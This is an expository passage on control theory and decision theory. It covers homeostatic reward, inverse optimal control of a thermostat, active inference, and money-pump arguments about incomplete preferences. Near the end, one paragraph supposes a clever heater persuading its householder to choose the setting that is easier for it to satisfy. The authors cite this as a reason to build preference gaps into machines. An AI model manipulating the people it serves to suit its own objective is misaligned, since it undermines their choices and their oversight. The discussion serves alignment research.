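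Reward can also differ from need in the case of food and water. In 1969, David McFarland trained two groups of thirsty animals to work for water, then offered them a new key. The group that received the water by mouth learned to use the key, but the group that received the same amount directly into the stomach did not, even though water satisfies thirst equally well by either route. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the reward must be an estimate of the fall in drive, which the animal makes from taste before the water has any effect. A reward maximiser therefore keeps its body stable only if the estimate is right on average.

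Very tasty food may break this condition. Keramati and Gutkin model it by adding a bonus B to the reward for each serving. If the drive is the squared deviation and a serving adds K units to the animal's reserves, the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by B/(2K). A bonus of 4 for servings of 1 unit makes the animal keep its reserves 2 units above the original setpoint. The animal would eat the same meals if it had no bonus but underestimated its reserves by 2 units, so we can't tell from its meals whether the cause is a taste bonus, a higher setpoint or a faulty measurement.

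Keramati and Gutkin point out that we can describe any settling point with an energy function that is lowest where the system settles. For the invented body, which settles at 70 kilograms, (W − 70)² is such a function, but it doesn't show that the body stores a setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin also acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards with a regulatory system behind them. It doesn't yet extend to company or novelty, so it doesn't explain Byrnes's examples of a joke and a beautiful view.

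### Aiming at a total

Some goals set a target for the total reward. A householder with an unusual contract might want her heating to use exactly 10 units of electricity in a day. An agent that sees only the time and the temperature cannot do this well, because the right action depends on how much electricity the heating has already used.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, solve such problems by including a running total of past rewards, which they call the stock, in the agent's state. Without discounting, we can start the heater's stock at −10 and add 1 for each unit it uses, so that the goal is to finish the day at 0. If the reward at each step is the fall in the stock's squared distance from 0, the rewards add up to the starting squared distance minus the final one, so the policy that finishes closest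 to 0 gets the highest return. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent in this general way to play the video game Pong, and it could finish with various scores in a range, depending on the stock they gave it at the start.

A goal with a target can therefore still be a maximisation problem, provided the agent's state contains the right record. The integral controller in the heated room also kept a running total, but of errors instead of rewards. However, Ávila Pires and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning methods cannot optimise some goals about the spread of possible returns, even with the stock.

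### Which thermostats are optimal?

Keramati and Gutkin started with a controller's goal and derived a reward from it. Control engineers have also started with a finished controller and asked what it optimises. Bellman and Kalaba solved some simple cases in "An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control" (1963). Rudolf Kalman's "When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?" analysed the problem in detail a year later.

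The heated room shows how this works. Let the outdoor temperature be 20 degrees, the same as the setpoint, so that no outside influence pushes the room away from it. Write x for the room's temperature minus 20. The room's equation then becomes:

x_next = 0.9x + u

The thermostat applies u = −kx, where k is its gain, so each step multiplies x by 0.9 − k. Suppose the household's penalty at each step is qx² for discomfort plus ru² for fuel, where q ≥ 0 and r > 0, so cooling is penalised as much as heating.

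At a gain of 0.4, the thermostat minimises the total of 0.44x² + u². If the room starts 10 degrees too cold, the total is 80. A gain of 0.3 leaves the room cold for longer and raises the total to 82.8, while a gain of 0.5 uses more power and raises it to 82.1. Someone who settled on 0.4 by trial and error, without thinking about any such total, would still have built the best possible thermostat for this particular trade-off.

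A gain of 1.2 also brings the room to the setpoint, since each step multiplies x by −0.3. The room overshoots each time, by less and less. But this thermostat is not optimal for any cost of the form qx² + ru². Compare it with a gain of 0.6, which multiplies x by +0.3:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x at gain 1.2 | 10 | −3 | 0.9 | −0.27 |
| x at gain 0.6 | 10 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Size of u at gain 1.2 | 12 | 3.6 | 1.08 | 0.32 |
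| Size of u at gain 0.6 | 6 | 1.8 | 0.54 | 0.16 |

At every step the two rooms are equally far from the setpoint, but the thermostat with the higher gain works twice as hard. The lower gain is therefore better however the household weighs comfort against fuel. In this room, only gains of at least 0 and less than 0.9 can be optimal for such a weighting.

Kalman showed that, when time runs continuously, any stable control law is optimal exactly when its return difference is at least 1 in size at every frequency. The return difference is the ratio of how far a regular disturbance would move the system without feedback to how far it moves it with feedback. The feedback must therefore never increase a disturbance's effect, whether the disturbance is slow like the seasons or fast like a draught.

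The condition changes when time runs in steps, as it does in the room. Suppose a disturbance alternately warms and cools the room by 1 degree. Without a thermostat, the temperature swings by 0.53 degrees to either side. A thermostat with a gain of 0.4 increases the swing to 0.67 degrees, because each correction arrives just as the disturbance changes direction, yet this thermostat is optimal for 0.44x² + u². The letter *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems* states a separate condition for systems that run in steps and discusses how they differ from continuous ones.

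### Allowing more objectives

The thermostat with a gain of 1.2 does minimise some objectives, such as (u + 1.2x)², which is zero when the thermostat follows its rule, u = −1.2x, and positive otherwise. This objective doesn't measure comfort or fuel.

A less obviously contrived objective is 3.07x² + 3xu + u². It is positive unless x and u are both zero, so it looks like an ordinary cost of being away from the setpoint and of using power. To check it, we can use the standard formula for the best gain, as given in *Local Solutions of the Dynamic Programming Equations*. For this room and a cost of qx² + 2sxu + ru², the formula is

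best gain = (0.9P + s) / (P + r)

where Px² is the lowest total cost from a starting point x. Here P is 1, s is 1.5 and r is 1, which gives 2.4/2 = 1.2. The middle term makes the difference. When the room is too warm and the thermostat cools it, x is positive and u negative, so 3xu lowers the cost. This objective gives credit for fighting the error vigorously, over and above any effect on the temperature.

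These numbers come from taking (u + 1.2x)², adding half the fall in x² from one step to the next, and doubling the result. The added part telescopes, as Keramati and Gutkin's rewards do, so its total is the same for every policy that brings the room to the setpoint. It therefore cannot change which policy is best, but it makes the objective look more natural.

The 2020 paper *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* proves more generally that every gain that stabilises such a system is optimal for some cost function of this kind. Whether a gain of 1.2 is optimal therefore depends on whether we accept the term in xu. A householder would have trouble explaining why the cost function should assign a lower cost to the same temperatures when her heater has worked harder. An engineer might accept the term anyway if she only wants a convenient way to describe a controller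 she already trusts.

Even when a controller's behaviour is optimal for some objective, that objective is rarely the only one. The thermostat with a gain of 0.4 minimises 0.44x² + u², but also (u + 0.4x)². *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020) finds that behaviour does not in general determine a unique objective for a broad class of random systems either.

### The utility function that fits everything

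If any function is allowed, every controller can trivially be described as a maximiser. We can define a function that equals 1 when the system does what it in fact does in each situation, and 0 when it does anything else. Every system that acts predictably maximises this function. If a system acts at random, we can score its probabilities instead of its individual actions. By this standard, even the thermostat with a gain of 2.0 is a perfect maximiser, because it minimises (u + 2x)², although its room swung further from the setpoint at every step.

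Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician who works on agents that do not maximise, accepts that such a function always exists. But he argues that being equivalent to a maximiser does not make an agent one, so as-if optimisation does not imply search optimisation. A real maximiser starts with a function, searches for its highest value and then acts, whereas in the trivial construction someone writes the function afterwards to match the action. Similarly, we may be able to find a reward for which a trained agent's policy is the best possible, but this doesn't mean that the training searched for the best policy. Heitzig is concerned about machines that select their behaviour by maximising an imperfect measure of what people want, and a function written afterwards plays no part in that selection.

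A better argument for utility functions than the trivial construction is that they can be short descriptions of systems that would otherwise need long ones, as "it plays to win" is for a chess program. Some defenders add that a utility description never needs to be much longer than any other, because we can take the shortest model of a system and add a few lines that assign 1 to its output. But the model already described the system without those lines. A utility function explains something when it is shorter than the mechanism or when it predicts what the system will do in new conditions. The trivial function is no shorter than the mechanism, and it doesn't predict new behaviour. If a system's usual action becomes impossible, for example, every other action has a value of 0, so the function doesn't predict which one the system will take.

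We can test whether a thermostat minimises 0.44x² + u² by changing its conditions. Suppose opening the vents makes the room lose three tenths of x in each step instead of one tenth. A machine that knows this and minimises the same cost will lower its gain from 0.4 to 0.27, because x now shrinks faster without any control. An ordinary thermostat keeps its gain of 0.4, which is still optimal for some cost, but only if the weight on discomfort rises from 0.44 to 1.05. To keep calling the thermostat a maximiser, we have to claim that its objective changed when the vents opened. It is simpler to say that it has a fixed gain.

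However, the test cannot show how a controller works. A designer could build one that looks up a gain for each vent position without comparing anything.

### Catching a ball

Baseball gives a real case in which a simple controller and a sophisticated optimiser behave alike. Marken's simulated fielder kept two visual quantities constant and reached the ball without calculating where it would land. One of them comes from a rule that the physicist Seville Chapman proposed in 1968. Ignore air resistance, and suppose that the fielder already stands where the ball will land. If the ball's horizontal speed is w and the acceleration of gravity is g, then t seconds after the hit

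tangent of the ball's angle above the horizon = gt / (2w)

The tangent grows at a steady rate. If its growth speeds up, the ball will land behind the fielder and he should run backwards, and if it slows down, he should run forwards. A fielder who keeps the growth steady will arrive at the right place without knowing g, w or the landing point. The acceleration of the tangent is the error, and its setpoint is zero.

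Other researchers hold that people predict the ball's path with an internal model of the physics. Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, built a simulated catcher that does this. At every step, it estimates where the ball is and where it is going, plans its movements for the rest of the flight, and carries out only the first of them. Its plan minimises a combination of the final distance from the ball, the final uncertainty about the ball's position, the uncertainty along the way, and the effort of running.

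The catcher has some human limitations. It sees the ball less precisely when the ball is further away or in the corner of its eye. It runs more slowly backwards than forwards, and its top speed comes from data on the sprinter Usain Bolt. But its program contains no rule about keeping angles steady.

In the first test, Belousov and colleagues simulated an earlier experiment with people, in which a ball flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and the catcher started about 6 metres from the landing point. The simulated catcher ran along a curved path, as people do. The tangent of the ball's angle grew steadily, and the catcher's sideways bearing to the ball stayed constant to within 5 degrees. The catcher's movements fitted four rules from the literature about as precisely as people's movements had. They still fitted the rules that well when the researchers doubled all the distances.

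In the second test, the ball flew over the catcher's head, too far for the catcher to reach the landing point by running backwards. The catcher turned away from the ball, sprinted, then turned to watch it again while running the last part sideways. None of the four rules described this catch, even in the final moments when the catcher was watching the ball. Good outfielders also turn their backs on a ball and run to the landing point, which a rule that needs constant sight of the ball cannot explain.

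Finally, Belousov and colleagues varied the catcher's reaction time and how unpredictably the ball moved. When the ball was predictable and reactions were slow, the best policy was to run straight to the predicted landing point. When the ball was less predictable, the catcher kept turning back to look at it. With slow reactions and a very unpredictable ball, the catcher missed. An outfielder has about 3 seconds to reach the ball and a reaction time of about a fifth of a second, so watching the ball works well. The player who receives the pitch has only a fraction of a second and may have to rely on prediction.

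Belousov and colleagues' simulation supports the claim that, under some conditions, an optimiser behaves as the rules of thumb describe. This is slightly weaker than their conclusion that apparent rules of thumb are really optimal solutions. Evidence that people follow the rules can't show whether they optimise, because an optimiser and Marken's controller can produce similar paths, although the controller does far less calculation. The over-the-head catch is better evidence of optimisation, since it requires some stored estimate of where the ball is going. A controller could still use that estimate, for instance by reducing the distance to the predicted landing point, but it would no longer be reacting only to current visual input.

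The choice of objective can have a similar effect to uncertainty. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) derives exact optimal policies for a pursuer, which range from heading straight for the target's predicted position to chasing its current position. Adding a penalty for being far from the target during the pursuit shifts the optimal policy towards chasing. So always moving to reduce the present error can be optimal for one return but not for another.

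### Active inference

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, replaces the reward with an expectation. Friston described the idea in 2012 as "optimal control without cost functions". The agent has a probability model of the situations it expects to be in, and acts to bring them about. A heater of this kind would have a model in which the room is very likely to be at 20 degrees. If the room is at 10, which is very improbable under that model, the heater warms it.

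The theory measures how improbable a situation is by its surprise, −ln p, where p is its probability. If the heater's expectation is a bell curve centred on 20 with a variance of one half, the surprise at temperature T is (T − 20)² plus a constant. Minimising surprise is then the same as minimising the squared error, or maximising a reward of −(T − 20)². Keramati and Gutkin themselves propose that their drive is equivalent to surprise, assuming that a species' usual internal states have probabilities proportional to e^(−drive).

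An agent that plans ahead also has to deal with uncertainty about what will happen. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, give the quantity it minimises, the expected free energy of a plan:

expected free energy = average of [ln P(states, given the plan) − ln P(states and observations)]

The first probability comes from the agent's predictions, the second from a separate model of its preferences, and the average is over what the agent predicts will happen. Da Costa and colleagues show that this quantity is the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk measures how far the predicted states differ from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty the agent would still have about its observations if it knew the true state. A room with a thermometer that shows "warm" or "cold" with equal probability adds ln 2, or about 0.69, of ambiguity. The agent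 therefore tends to go where its observations are informative.

With an accurate thermometer there is no ambiguity, but such an agent can still differ from a reward maximiser. Suppose its preference model gives a warm evening a probability of 0.9 and a cold one 0.1. It can choose a reliable heater, which always works, or an unreliable one, which fails on a tenth of evenings. To compare it with a reward maximiser, let the reward for each outcome be the logarithm of its preferred probability:

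| Heater | Chance of a warm evening | Expected reward | Uncertainty about the outcome | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 1 | −0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Unreliable | 0.9 | −0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The last column is the negative of the sum of the previous two. A reward maximiser chooses the reliable heater. The active inference agent chooses the unreliable one, because its predictions then match its preferences exactly, including the tenth of evenings that it expects to be cold. In Da Costa and colleagues' terms, the uncertainty counts in the plan's favour because the agent will learn something from seeing how the evening turns out.

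The difference disappears if every plan offers the same amount of information, because the plans then differ only in expected reward. In this sense, reward maximisation is a special case of active inference. Strong preferences can also make the two agents agree. If the preference model gives warm evenings a probability of 0.999, the reliable heater has an expected free energy of 0.001 and the unreliable one 0.37, so both agents choose the reliable heater.

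Da Costa and colleagues also claim the converse, that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves exactly like an active inference agent with some predictions and preferences. The main assumption is that the agent responds deterministically to its environment, if we describe the environment in enough detail. They cite work by Baltieri and Buckley that treats even the standard industrial controller, with its proportional and integral terms, as active inference. But like the trivial utility function, a theory that can redescribe every agent reveals little about any one of them until somebody specifies that agent's predictions and preferences. Da Costa and colleagues suggest using the translation to compare what different models assume, which does not require it to be the true account of any of them.

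### Predictions instead of commands

As a theory of the nervous system, active inference makes more specific claims. *Action Prevents Error* (Vance, 2017) compares it with optimal feedback control, a leading theory of movement. In optimal feedback control, the brain calculates a command and sends it to the muscles, with a copy going to the system that estimates the result. In active inference, predictions take the place of separate commands. To reach for a cup, the brain predicts the sensations of an arm that is already reaching. The arm is not moving yet, so the prediction is wrong, and reflexes in the spinal cord move the arm until the error disappears. The signal that travels to the muscle is an error signal, much as in Powers's hierarchy, where higher loops move a limb by changing its setpoint.

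Vance raises a difficulty for this account. If the brain predicts that the arm is reaching and the senses indicate that it isn't, the brain could remove the error by either moving the arm or correcting the prediction. The account must explain why the brain doesn't just correct the prediction. Supporters of active inference answer that the brain adjusts how much weight it gives to signals from the arm. Vance is unconvinced and prefers a version in which the brain sends real commands that *prevent* errors.

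A related puzzle is why an agent that wants to avoid surprise doesn't sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. One answer is that the brain cannot revise certain predictions, such as its prediction of blood sugar. When blood sugar drops, the agent can remove the error only by eating. A prediction that the agent acts on and cannot revise is hard to distinguish from a setpoint. Vance accepts this answer for blood sugar but points out that most goals are flexible, and a person reaching for a cup has to revise many predictions on the way.

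In *The utilitarian brain*, Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2024) object that the underlying theory has no adequate notion of preference. They examined attempts to explain decision-making solely as minimising prediction error and uncertainty, and found that these could not account for people's behaviour in certain tasks, including some in which people choose repeatedly between uncertain options. They recommend modelling information and reward as separate factors, so that experimenters can measure how much each contributes. The objection applies less to Da Costa and colleagues' agents, which have a preference model, but someone still has to supply that model, just as the householder supplied the number 20.

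## Does having preferences imply optimising?

Critics of non-optimising agents hold that anyone who gives an agent preferences has already made it an optimiser. Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent's preferences guide its choices.
2. If others can exploit those preferences, the agent or its circumstances will correct them.
3. Preferences that nobody can exploit fit a utility function.
4. Acting on preferences that fit a utility function is optimising.

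In this argument, exploiting an agent means leading it to an outcome that is worse by its own standards than one it could have had, even though it knew all the offers in advance. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley traces the link between exploitation and utility functions to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Writers on AI safety have since used this link to predict that advanced systems will maximise something, whatever their designers intended.

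### Do preferences guide choice?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways to interpret a preference for one option over another: as a disposition to choose it, as liking it more, or as judging it better all things considered. If a preference is a disposition to choose, preferences guide choice by definition. If it is a liking or a judgement, the claim that preferences guide choice is about psychology and has exceptions, such as a smoker who judges it better to stop but lights another cigarette.

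These interpretations give different answers for a thermostat. If its setpoint is 20 degrees, we can rank temperatures by their distance from it, with 20 first, then 19 and 21 tied, then 18 and 22 tied. This ranking is complete and transitive, and the function −|T − 20| represents it. However, we supply the ranking, and the heater does not use it.

The proportional controller's dispositions may point to a different preference ordering. It lets a room at 20 degrees cool to 18, so if we judge by what it does, it prefers 18 to 20.

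Johanna Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, describes how preferences, understood as mental states, can misrepresent what a person cares about. People usually form a preference near the end of deliberation, by combining their attitudes to particular features, such as pain or money, and they can combine them badly. A thermostat can misread the temperature, but it has no deeper concerns for its ordering to misrepresent.

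Counting thermostats as having preferences makes the argument's premise easier to satisfy but weakens its conclusion. Anything that follows from having preferences must then be true of thermostats, which reach their targets without comparing options.

### What the utility theorem proves

The step from unexploitable preferences to a utility function relies on the theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which give each outcome a known probability. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with a single prize. The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet the four conditions of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if some function u gives every outcome a number such that

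the agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when the average of u under X is at least its average under Y

Measuring the householder's utilities shows how the conditions produce these numbers. Her best outcome is a warm evening, which we assign a utility of 1, and her worst is an evening in an unheated house, which we assign 0. Suppose she must choose between a cool evening for certain and a lottery that gives a warm evening with probability p and an unheated one otherwise. She takes the cool evening when p is 0 and the lottery when p is 1. By completeness, she can compare the two at every value of p in between, and by continuity, she is indifferent at some value. Independence implies that a higher chance of a warm evening always improves the lottery, so there is only one such value. If it is 0.8, a cool evening has a utility of 0.8.

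We can use this number to predict choices she has never faced. A coin toss between a cool evening and an unheated one has an average utility of 0.4, so she should prefer a lottery with a 45 per cent chance of a warm evening, which has 0.45. When we built her utility function by counting options, only the order of the numbers mattered. Here the differences between them matter too, although the zero and the unit are still arbitrary.

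The theorem does not specify how she chooses. She might calculate averages, follow habits or look up her answers in a printed table, and the same u would represent her choices. The theorem also does not restrict what u can assign value to, so it allows functions as contrived as the one that fits every predictable system.

Exploitation does not appear in the theorem either. Thornley examined the other results that writers cite as "coherence theorems" and found that none of them shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation. The theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey also derive a utility function from conditions on preferences. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.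 According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness.

Without completeness, we cannot measure the householder's utilities. Suppose she prefers an airy evening to any lottery with less than a 60 per cent chance of warmth, but has no view when the chance is higher, even if warmth is certain. No value of p makes her indifferent, and an airy evening could have any utility from 0.6 upwards. Since the theorem holds in both directions and her preferences are incomplete, no utility function represents them.

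### Optimal and maximal options

An agent who cannot rank every pair of options can still choose. In "Maximization and the Act of Choice" (1997), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished two standards. An option is optimal if the agent finds it at least as good as every other option, and maximal if the agent prefers no other option to it. When preferences are complete and transitive, the two standards select the same options, but when preferences are incomplete, an option can be maximal without being optimal.

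The warm evening is A, the airy evening is B, and the cool evening is A−, which is the same as A but two degrees cooler. The householder prefers A to A− and has no view on how B compares with either.

| Option | At least as good as all the others? | Does she prefer another option? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (warm) | no, she has no view on A and B | no | maximal |
| B (airy) | no, she has no view on B and either of the others | no | maximal |
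| A− (cool) | no | yes, A | neither |

None of her options is optimal, but her preferences still guide her choice by ruling out the cool evening. The Maximization Rule in Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) lets her choose any option to which she prefers no other. In Sen's vocabulary, someone who follows this rule maximises without optimising. So part of the dispute over whether preferences imply optimisation is about which of the two words to use.

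The householder would accept either the warm or the airy evening, but she isn't necessarily indifferent between them. Thornley gives a test that separates indifference from a gap in someone's preferences. If a person is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollars, adding a dollar to either pot makes her prefer it. If she can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, an extra dollar with the egg may still leave her without a preference. If the householder still has no preference after her energy company takes a pound off the bill for a warm evening, she has a gap. Having to choose an evening doesn't show that she is indifferent, because she might choose arbitrarily without finding the options equally good.

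Such gaps are common. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences, and give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They propose that people evaluate options by several distinct values, combine the results into a ranking where they can, and then decide, even if the ranking has gaps. Some gaps don't matter to the choice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who prefers one of five objects to the rest need not rank the other four.

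In *Economics without Preferences*, Michael Mandler finds signs of incomplete preferences in people's attitudes to the environment. People consistently say that a small loss of environmental quality would do far more harm than an equal improvement would do good. Someone with a smooth utility function would value both nearly equally. Mandler infers that people often have a range of acceptable exchange rates between goods instead of a single rate.

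Standard decision theory classes people with incomplete preferences as irrational and doesn't cover how they should choose. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, argue for extending the theory to these people because such preferences are so common in ordinary life.

### Can someone exploit a gap?

Money pumps work well against cyclic preferences, even when the victim knows which offers are coming. The stamp collector, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, can stop after the first swap if she knows that the dealer will offer three. Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. The collector holds A, and the dealer first offers to let her keep it and make no more offers if she pays him 10 cents. If she refuses, he will offer B for A, and if she refuses that too, he will offer C for A.

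She reasons backwards, and her preferences determine each choice. At the last offer she would take C, so at the middle offer she is choosing between B and C, and she would take B. At the first offer she must therefore choose between ending up with B and paying 10 cents to keep A. She is willing to pay 10 cents to have A instead of B, so she pays for a stamp she already owned.

The pump for incomplete preferences, which Thornley credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang, goes from A to B to A−. Suppose the householder has set the house to warm. Her housemate suggests airy instead, and she may agree because she doesn't prefer warm to airy. He then suggests cool, and she may agree again because she doesn't prefer airy to cool. She ends up with a cool house even though she prefers a warm one and could have kept it. Unlike the collector, she could have refused either swap without acting against any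 of her preferences.

Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss by forbidding an agent to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the warm evening, the householder may keep the airy one but not accept the cool one. Thornley also proves that the rule never makes the householder act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices.

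Suppose she has given up warm and now faces two options, one of which the rule forbids because it is worse than warm. The rule would go against her preferences only if she preferred the forbidden option to the other one. But then, by transitivity, the other option would also be worse than warm. She would have foreseen this and would not have given up warm.

Gustafsson objects to a rule that depends on the past. He defends Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. When the housemate suggests the cool evening, the householder can have either an airy evening or a cool one, and she prefers neither to the other. In an online reply to Thornley, Gustafsson argues that she has no reason at that point to rule out the cool one, and that she should not be concerned that she could have kept the house warm. He adds that the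 rule is not new and that his book criticises it.

His principle has some appeal. Suppose two householders have the same preferences and the same two options left. It seems odd that the first may choose a cool evening and the second may not, only because the second was once offered a warm one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude instead that the success of Thornley's rule is a reason to doubt the principle.

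However, the argument from preferences to optimisation relies on exploitation to force agents to complete their preferences, and a householder who follows Thornley's rule is not exploited. Even if Gustafsson is right that she is irrational, she suffers no loss that would lead her to change. To follow the rule, she only has to remember what she has turned down, much as the integral controller keeps track of past errors.

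Completeness matters a great deal because, as Thornley points out, Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions assume it. Gustafsson claims only something close to a money pump for continuity. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, he argues that even the pump for transitivity fails if preferences may be incomplete.

### Losing a gain

An agent can also do badly by missing an improvement. Suppose the householder starts with a cool evening. Her housemate offers an airy one, and only if she accepts will he later offer to swap that for a warm one. Simple rules that protect her in one of these situations let her down in the other:

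| Rule | Starts warm, offered airy, then cool | Starts cool, offered airy, then warm |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any swap unless the new option is worse | cool | warm |
| Swap only for something better | warm | cool |
| Compare whole plans before starting | warm or airy | warm or airy |

Mandler recommends something like the rule in the second row. He argues that agents without settled preferences risk harming their interests by choosing arbitrarily, and that keeping the status quo is the most obvious protection. On his account, the status quo bias that psychologists observe is often a sensible precaution. But the table shows that a householder who never accepts an unranked option can't use one to reach something better.

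Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that a rule based on whole plans avoids both kinds of loss. The agent first works out which plans are acceptable from where it stands. It then picks any of these plans that none of the others beat at an earlier stage. In both situations in the table, the agent rejects any plan that ends with a cool evening, because a plan that ends with a warm one is available. The result also covers decisions that depend partly on chance. The agent's preferences don't need to be fully transitive, as long as they contain no cycle in which every option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly preferred to the next.

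An agent that follows Petersen's rule might gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Once the householder has swapped warm for airy, she refuses cool, just as she would if she preferred airy to cool. After thousands of such choices, her preferences might have no gaps left in practice.

Petersen argues that an agent's choices don't fill gaps in its preferences if it knew all the options from the beginning. In his example, a hungry and thirsty mule cannot rank a bale of hay and a bucket of water placed in different directions. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach, but its preferences allowed either. If options appear that the agent had never considered, its earlier choices can fill some of the gaps. Petersen proves a limit on how many gaps can be filled, at least when chance plays no part, and some sets of options always remain unranked.

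Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest leaving such gaps in a machine's preferences on purpose. Suppose a heater has "home" and "away" settings, and "away" is easier to satisfy. If the heater adds up its scores under both settings, it scores higher when the householder leaves it on "away", and a sufficiently clever heater might persuade her to do so. If it instead has complete preferences within each fixed schedule of settings but none between schedules, it has no reason to favour one schedule over another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to build such gaps into large systems.

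### A committee that orders pizza

John Wentworth once held that agents with incomplete preferences need not lose anything. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that such agents have a reason to complete their preferences even if nobody tries to exploit them. Their example is a committee of two, John and David, who share a pizza and replace it only with one that both prefer. Each has a utility for every topping:

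| Topping | John | David | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so the committee has a gap between anchovy and each of the other two. The householder has the same pattern of preferences, and we can model her as a committee too, with one utility function for comfort and another for fresh air.

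Before any offers arrive, John and David can sign a contract in which each gives up his veto some of the time. Suppose that without the contract they would have mushroom pizza on 30 of 100 evenings, anchovy on 30 and pepperoni on 40. The contract turns 10 of the mushroom pizzas into anchovy and 10 of the anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. They use random numbers to decide when each veto applies, so that the two changes balance. Anchovy stays at 30, mushroom falls to 20 and pepperoni rises to 50. John's average utility rises from 2.1 to 2.2, and David's from 2.0 to 2.1.

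If John and David both give up these vetoes altogether, the committee has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with this kind of gap are unstable, because an agent can always gain by filling it. They present their argument as a sketch and name several weaknesses. One is that John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. Another is that if they expect different offers, there may be no contract that both like.

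Petersen rejects their conclusion that incomplete preferences lead to such losses. Like the householder in the second row of the earlier table, the committee loses because it swaps only for something better. If it compared whole plans, it would reject any plan if another was better for both members, and could get the gain without first completing its preferences.

But a committee that does this may behave like one that has signed the contract. Suppose the committee can also choose between plans at random. Then any plan that can't be improved for one member without making the other worse off maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. With equal weights, the sum ranks the toppings in the same order as the contract. If John's utilities count three times as much as David's, mushroom scores 7 and anchovy 6, so the order of those two changes.

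Planning ahead therefore makes the committee's behaviour fit a utility function for the decisions it has planned. Its preferences are still incomplete because they don't determine the weights, and it could use different weights in another plan. Wentworth and Lorell would need a further argument to show that it must use the same weights in every plan.

### Does exploitation correct preferences?

Nothing guarantees that an exploited agent will change. A thermostat with an ice pack strapped to its sensor heats the house all day and does the same the next day. The problem is corrected only if the agent learns, a designer notices the loss, or competition removes the agent. People can also keep exploitable preferences for years because nobody bothers to exploit them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Laibson and Yariv's argument that traders who run money pumps disappear in a competitive market, which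 protects their potential victims.

Fully coherent preferences can also be impractical. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Camara's proof that, for a large class of utility functions, no practical amount of computation is enough to make choices that always meet the conditions of expected utility theory. An agent with limited resources may do better to accept an occasional loss than to check all its choices against one another.

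Even an agent that responds to a loss can change how it chooses without changing its preferences. Thoma shows that this is possible even when the preferences are cyclic. She uses a rule that forbids an option X if the agent prefers some other option both to X and to every option that the agent likes less than X. This rule forbids the stamp collector from ending up with A minus 10 cents, because A meets both conditions.

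Gustafsson points out that the rule fails if the collector applies it to each offer separately, because A is no longer available by the time she could pay to get it back. Thoma would apply it to the whole series of choices, which sometimes requires the collector to refuse a swap she prefers. The householder, whose preferences are incomplete, never has to refuse a preferred swap. The risk of exploitation is therefore a better reason to give up cyclic preferences than to complete incomplete ones.

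### Which kinds of optimisation follow?

If the utility function may depend on everything the agent has done, we can write one to fit any behaviour, so as-if optimisation follows without any of the four steps. It is more informative to ask whether a function that gives each outcome a fixed value can fit the behaviour. Showing that it can requires the claim that unexploitable preferences fit a utility function, which fails for incomplete preferences. Suppose the householder always takes warm over cool, but when she hasn't already turned down another option, her choice between warm and airy varies, and so does her choice between airy and cool. No fixed values fit these choices, because warm and cool would both have to equal airy, yet warm would have to be worth more than cool. If she follows Petersen's rule, nobody can exploit these preferences.

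If preferences guide choice, a competent agent with preferences is a target-seeking optimiser. A householder who plans ahead and controls the heating and the windows will end the evening with a warm or airy house, whatever their initial settings. If a window sticks or the boiler cuts out, she works around it. The gap in her preferences between warm and airy gives her two acceptable outcomes instead of one, but she still avoids a cool evening, whether or not a utility function represents her. The implication fails without competence. An airline passenger, for example, prefers to land on time but does nothing that makes this more likely.

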